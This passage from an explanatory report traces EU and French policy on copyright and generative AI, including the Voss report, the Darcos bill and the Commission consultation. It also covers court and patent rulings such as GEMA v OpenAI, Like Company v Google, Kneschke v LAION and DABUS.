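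COMMUNIA, an association that campaigns for the public domain, called the report incoherent and too favourable to press publishers. Much in the text supports both complaints. Parliament wants publishers to have full control over AI's use of their content, including the right to withhold it (paragraphs 5 and 6), but it also wants AI models to take in the "full spectrum" of press publications (recital AC), which is impossible if some publishers refuse. Parliament also asked the Commission to consider making AI companies compensate news outlets for lost traffic and revenue (paragraph 7), but did not ask for the same for illustrators or translators. Its reason was the importance of the press to democracy. That may justify extra help for newspapers, but an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator has much the same economic complaint.

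The technology industry mainly objects that the rules would burden European developers. Parliament in effect answers this in paragraph 16, which would apply the same rules to American and Chinese competitors. That addresses unequal treatment but not cost, and a start-up would find it harder than Google to produce an itemised list.

### The Darcos bill

France came close to a final vote on its own presumption of use. In April 2026, the Senate unanimously passed a single-article bill introduced by Laure Darcos, a senator in the group Les Indépendants, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026). Under the bill, courts in civil cases would presume that an AI provider had used a work if any sign from the system's development, deployment or output made this plausible.

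The French bill's presumption has a different trigger from Parliament's. If an image generator produced a picture with a blurred version of a photographer's watermark, that could be enough for the French presumption to apply, whatever the company had disclosed. Under the Voss report, the presumption would depend on whether the company had met its transparency duties, not on the watermark, so a company that had met them could avoid it.

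Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, argued that companies could not prove they had never used a work, as the bill would require, and that the bill would multiply lawsuits and harm French AI. The first point is partly right. A company with complete records can search them for a book or a song, which is one reason to keep them. But a search for a photographer's original file may miss a cropped copy taken from someone else's website.

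The French developer Mistral and the industry body Afnum also opposed the bill, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). Industry representatives warned that some models might leave France, but Boero's *Les Français privés de certaines IA* (2026) notes that they did not name any. Without an example, it is hard to tell whether the risk is real or just a lobbying argument.

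The National Assembly had already run out of time for the bill in June (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale*). The Socialists then put it on the agenda for 19 November, a day reserved for their proposals. The culture committee adopted a compromise amendment the day before (Burnod, 2026, *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos*). But according to Burnod (2026, *PPL Darcos*), President Macron's party group tried to slow the bill down, and then the far-right National Rally did the same with a series of sub-amendments. The day ended before deputies reached the bill. They have not rejected it, but it needs another place on the agenda.

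### The Commission's reply and consultation

The Commission replied to Parliament in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). It welcomed the resolution and said it was preparing a review of the 2019 directive, including the text and data mining exceptions. It said it would "explore the need" for changes to copyright law or additional measures. It left the meaning of Article 4 to the Court of Justice, which had a case pending.

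The reply is most concrete on opt-outs. The Commission was finishing a study of a register that would use digital fingerprints, which are compact codes computed from the content. If a fan copies the photographer's picture to a blog, the robots.txt opt-out on her own website doesn't cover the copy, but a crawler could still recognise the picture by its fingerprint. The Commission described the register as a complementary tool and mentioned the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, which bars countries from making copyright depend on formalities such as registration.

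On licensing, the Commission promised to explore measures to pay rights holders in line with the market value of their work. On transparency, it mostly described the existing template, though it would consider further ways to help rights holders get the information they need. It did not address the three demands that would cost AI companies most. It listed paragraphs 24 and 21 among the points it was answering, but did not mention the presumption of use in the first or payment for past use in the second. It left out paragraph 16, on models trained abroad, entirely.

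Séjourné had himself joined the Commission in December 2024 as executive vice-president for prosperity and industrial strategy, a portfolio that covers industry and the single market. Copyright belongs to Virkkunen's technology portfolio. The Commission's reply names no commissioner, so it is not evidence that Séjourné was involved in it.

After a call for evidence earlier in the year, the Commission opened a targeted consultation on copyright on 29 September 2026, with a deadline of 3 November. The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026) lists four subjects: protected content in AI, piracy of live events, a payment right for music performers and producers, and scientific research. The Commission spoke of "possible future measures" without committing to any.

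Parliament's Culture and Education Committee has meanwhile addressed AI and creativity in its own text. Voss's political group, the EPP Group, presented that text in *Europe must put human creativity at the heart of its AI ambitions* (2026) as a way to protect creators and help artists make a living.

### Pressure from the member states

Support among EU governments for a German call for legislation grew quickly in November. On 17 November, Euronews reported in *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) that eleven states were behind it. Two days later, in *IA et droit d'auteur*, Burnod (2026) expected twelve, and French rights holders were pressing their government to support it. When the culture ministers met in Brussels on 20 November, fifteen states supported the call, including France, Poland and Spain, as Hesse (2026) reported in *KI und Urheberrecht*.

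The fifteen asked the Commission for a proposal as soon as possible and want AI companies to pay rights holders appropriately. Wolfram Weimer, the German minister of state for culture, also called for more transparency about training data and better enforcement, while preserving AI companies' lawful access to protected content. These aims are close to the Voss report's, but they are much less specific.

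On 3 December thirteen states, again led by Germany, called for a revision of EU copyright law that would oblige AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026). The Council cannot vote on such a law until the Commission proposes one. Passing it would then normally take the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population, so the thirteen would need at least two more.

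## How have courts and patent offices treated the same questions?

German courts have accepted that the text and data mining exception can cover copying for AI training, much as Parliament assumed in 2020. But a Munich court held that it does not cover song lyrics that remain in the finished model. Courts and patent offices have required a human author or inventor for machine-made works and inventions. The EU Court of Justice has not yet ruled on any of these questions. Its first case on generative AI, Like Company v Google, was awaiting judgment in early December 2026.

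### Kneschke v LAION

LAION is a German non-profit association that publishes free datasets for training image generators. In 2021 it downloaded a picture by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock agency's website, used software to check that the picture matched its caption, and added the link and caption to a dataset with almost 6 billion entries. The agency's terms of use prohibited automated downloading. Kneschke sued over the download.

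The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. As the law firm REVERA explains, the court relied on the exception for scientific research, which rightsholders cannot opt out of, and did not decide whether Article 4 applied. The agency's terms therefore did not affect the outcome.

In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court rejected Kneschke's appeal and held that Article 4 also covered the download. The agency had written its prohibition in ordinary English, and the court was not persuaded that software could have interpreted it in 2021. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

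The German digital industry association Bitkom cites the case in *Policy paper update on AI and copyright* (2026) as recognition that Article 4 applies to AI training. That is a fair reading of the court's approach, but LAION copied the picture to build a dataset and did not train a model on it. The judges did not have to decide what happens if a trained model can reproduce the picture.

### GEMA v OpenAI

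In November 2025, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright both by storing song lyrics in its models and by reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers. GEMA, the German collecting society for composers and lyricists, had sued over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT had produced largely word for word in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns and no texts, and that users are responsible for what they generate. The court rejected both arguments, but its first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

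The court treated the stages of an AI model's life separately, and the TDM exception applies to them differently:

1. A developer downloads the lyrics and stores them in a training dataset. This is a copy, but its purpose is analysis, so Article 4 can permit it. The developer may keep the copy for as long as the analysis requires.
2. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text, and the software adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to reduce the errors. Any copies that the computer makes along the way still serve the analysis.
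3. Most texts leave only a faint trace in the parameters. If a text appears many times in the data, however, the model may be able to reproduce it almost exactly. The Munich court regarded lyrics memorised in this way as a new copy, which the analysis does not need, so the exception does not cover it.
4. A user asks for the lyrics and the chatbot displays them. This is another copy, and analysis is no longer the purpose.

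The third step is the controversial one. EU law defines reproduction broadly, as copying "by any means and in any form", so it should not matter that nobody can locate a song within the model. A compressed music file is also unreadable without software. But a week before the Munich judgment, the High Court in London held in Getty Images v Stability AI that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" under British law, because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The rulings conflict less than they seem to, because the Munich judges had near-verbatim lyrics as evidence of storage.

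A guest post on the copyright blog IPKat, *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, offers developers another defence. It describes memorisation as an unintended error that the law could excuse as "incidental inclusion", the rule that protects a film-maker when a painting happens to appear in the background of a scene. This argument may work for a stray sentence, but it is much less persuasive when a chatbot supplies a hit song's lyrics on request.

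The Munich judgment did not settle how authors can opt out. OpenAI said that its datasets had been compiled in accordance with robots.txt, but Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* points out that the court did not need to examine this once it had found copies in the model. An author may therefore have a claim without having opted out if a model has memorised her work, but she still depends on the opt-out if the model was trained on her work and cannot reproduce it.

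### Like Company v Google

Like Company runs Hungarian news portals funded by advertising. In July 2023 one of them reported that the singer Kozsó wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Google's chatbot Gemini to summarise the article. According to *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026), the answer described a 25-metre pool and local critics, neither of which was in the article. Like Company relies on the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of news publications, and does not claim copyright in the articles.

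The court in Budapest put four questions to the Court of Justice, two on training and two on the chatbot's answers. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, recommended that they decline to answer the training questions, because there was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* had made a similar point much earlier, calling the link between the training question and the facts "spurious at best".

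Szpunar nevertheless gave his view, concluding that training involves copying but that the TDM exception generally permits it, according to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits. Developers may not use obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Robots.txt counts as an opt-out, and a sentence in a website's terms of use might too, if current crawlers can reliably interpret it. Language models have become much better at processing ordinary English, so terms like those that failed in Hamburg for a 2021 download could be valid today.

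Szpunar distinguished facts from wording in the chatbot's answers. Gemini can report that a singer wants dolphins, but Google may infringe the publisher's right if the chatbot gets around a paywall or other technical barrier, or if its answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Google would be responsible if such copying were inherent in its business model or if it had not taken adequate precautions. Rijo reports that Szpunar thought the dolphin summary probably did not infringe. Szpunar's approach gives publishers far less than the Voss report, in which Parliament wanted AI systems to need publishers' express consent before using their content in this way.

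The opinion does not bind the judges, who have begun deliberating, and no date is set for the judgment. If they follow Szpunar on admissibility, they will not address how Article 4 applies to training. The Commission, which left that question to the Court in its reply to Parliament, would then have to wait for another case or propose a rule itself. Szpunar also warned that some of his views on the hypothetical questions were provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

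### Was the exception meant for generative AI?

The best argument for developers is the wording of the 2019 directive. It defines text and data mining as any automated technique for "analysing text and data in digital form in order to generate information", including patterns, trends and correlations. Training fits this description well, since a language model learns which words tend to follow which others. Legislators could have excluded generative models in the AI Act but instead required their providers to respect opt-outs from the directive's Article 4 exception, which would make little sense if the exception never applied to them.

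Opponents argue from the exception's purpose. A researcher who mines 10,000 medical articles for links between a drug and a side effect wants the facts in them. The developer of a text or image generator also wants to learn how people write and draw, and the product can compete with their work. Dornis and Lucchi argue in *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law* (2025) that such substitution matters under the three-step test because it affects a work's normal exploitation. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of academics, takes a middle position, accepting that the exception can cover some training operations but not everything from compiling a dataset to generating an image.

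Szpunar found that the three-step test did not require a narrower reading. He seems right about the wording. The argument about competition is harder to dismiss, because the directive addresses it mainly through the opt-out, which protects authors only if developers notice it and outsiders can check that they obeyed it. Szpunar referred rights holders to the AI Act's training-data summary for that check, according to Cornelißen, but the first summaries were too vague to allow it.

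Schrepel (2026) makes a related criticism in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*. He counts 34 assumptions about markets in the opinion, 18 of them without a source. The central assumption is that publishers can bargain with AI companies, but he says no competition authority has found that they can. A small portal that depends on Google for its readers may have a legal right to refuse that it cannot use in practice.

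Not all academics side with the publishers. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, accept that Like Company has a plausible complaint but call the reference problematic and urge the Court to be cautious.

### When is a machine-made image a "work"?

EU copyright protects a work if it is the author's own intellectual creation, meaning that a person made free and creative choices that are visible in the result. Effort alone is not enough, and artistic quality is irrelevant. In Painer, a 2011 case about a portrait photograph, the Court of Justice found that a photographer can make such choices before the shot (pose and lighting), during it (framing and angle) and afterwards (developing or editing).

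A study for the Commission applied this reasoning to AI in November 2020, five weeks after Parliament's resolution. *Trends and Developments in Artificial Intelligence*, its authors' summary published by Wolters Kluwer, divides the process into conception, execution and redaction (editing and finishing). Even if the machine dominates the execution, a person can still be an author through the other two phases. That person need not predict exactly what the system will produce, as long as the result stays within their general creative intention.

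In 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague rejected a copyright claim by a man who had asked an image generator for a picture of hands signing a contract and then found it on a law firm's website. The court held that an AI system cannot be an author, and that he had not proved that the image was his own creative work. A photographer who types "a harbour at dawn" into an image generator and picks the best of twenty results probably has no copyright in the picture. The idea is hers, but copyright does not protect ideas, and the generator determined the composition, colours and light. She would have a better case if she had written a long, detailed series of instructions, because more of the choices in the picture could be traced to her.

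If she then repaints the boats, changes the light and adds a figure from one of her own photographs, she is very likely an author, at least of what she contributed. Italy's Court of Cassation took a similar approach in 2023 in a dispute over a digital flower used as a stage set. It said that using software does not rule out copyright, but a court must examine how far the software replaced the artist's own creative work.

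Finally, suppose she sets up a program that invents a new harbour scene every night and posts it online without her seeing it. Nobody conceived or edited the individual pictures, so they are not works under the Commission study's test. The study assumed in 2020 that fully autonomous creation did not exist and would not for the foreseeable future. That assumption now looks wrong, but the test still gives a clear answer.

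On 9 July 2026, France's advisory council on copyright, the CSPLA, discussed a report with a similar method. According to Wery's *Créer avec l'IA* (2026), the report separates "synthetic" output, made without significant human intervention, from "hybrid" work, in which a person keeps an active creative role. Hybrid work has to pass the same originality test as human work made without AI. A court would look for creative choices before, during and after generation, and would distinguish directing the machine from merely delegating the task to it. The report rejects a new definition of originality and a special right for AI output.

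The Voss report is stricter in tone than the 2020 resolution, in which Parliament wrote only that works produced autonomously by AI "might not" qualify for copyright. In paragraph 25 of the report, members insisted that fully AI-generated content that does not meet the criteria for copyright should remain ineligible, and that its public domain status should be clear. The first demand is close to circular, since content that fails those criteria is unprotected anyway, and it does not help with the harbour at dawn example.

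The Commission study found that other rights, which need no human author, may protect machine-made output. A record producer, for example, has a right in a sound recording even if no person composed the music. To put AI-generated songs fully in the public domain, legislators would have to limit these rights too. The study found no need for immediate changes to the law, but warned that publishers might put a human name on machine-made texts, because EU law presumes that the named person is the author.

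### Ownership and lawful training

The 2020 resolution also made any rights in an AI-generated work conditional on lawful use of the protected material behind it. Neither the AI Act nor the Voss report contains this condition, and the courts in the cases above did not apply it. They treated whether a new work is original and whether someone infringed an older one as separate questions. In Munich, GEMA could sue OpenAI for reproducing its members' lyrics without anyone having to decide who owned ChatGPT's answers.

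It is more practical to decide whether an output is protected separately from whether the training was lawful. Under the 2020 condition, the owner of a heavily edited image might lose her rights because a developer she had never dealt with had used pirated pictures, which she could hardly check in advance. If Szpunar is right about Article 4, most lawful training would satisfy the condition anyway.

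### DABUS and machine-made inventions

In 2018 the American computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the European Patent Office (EPO) for patents on a food container and a flashing emergency light. He named DABUS, an AI system he had built, as the inventor of both, and said that it had devised them without a human inventor.

The EPO, which is not an EU body, refused both applications in January 2020, nine months before Parliament rejected legal personality for AI. Its Board of Appeal confirmed in December 2021 that an inventor must be a person with legal capacity. The UK Supreme Court reached the same result under British law in 2023. Both later rulings are consistent with Parliament's position, which was already the EPO's practice when Parliament adopted it.

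The call to protect technical creations has had more success than these defeats suggest. Thaler lost because he named a machine as the inventor, not because the offices found AI-generated inventions unpatentable. The EPO's board said it knew of no case law preventing the user or owner of such a machine from naming himself as the inventor. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted the container application with Thaler named as the inventor and a note that he had caused DABUS to generate the invention. The court required only a human contribution that significantly influenced the result.

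A company can thus often patent an invention made largely by AI under existing law, if it can name a person who played a sufficient role. The German judges assumed that no system yet looked for technical solutions without human preparation or influence. If an AI system both chose and solved the problem, the person who switched it on would have a much weaker claim to be the inventor, and the gap that Parliament noticed in 2020 would remain.
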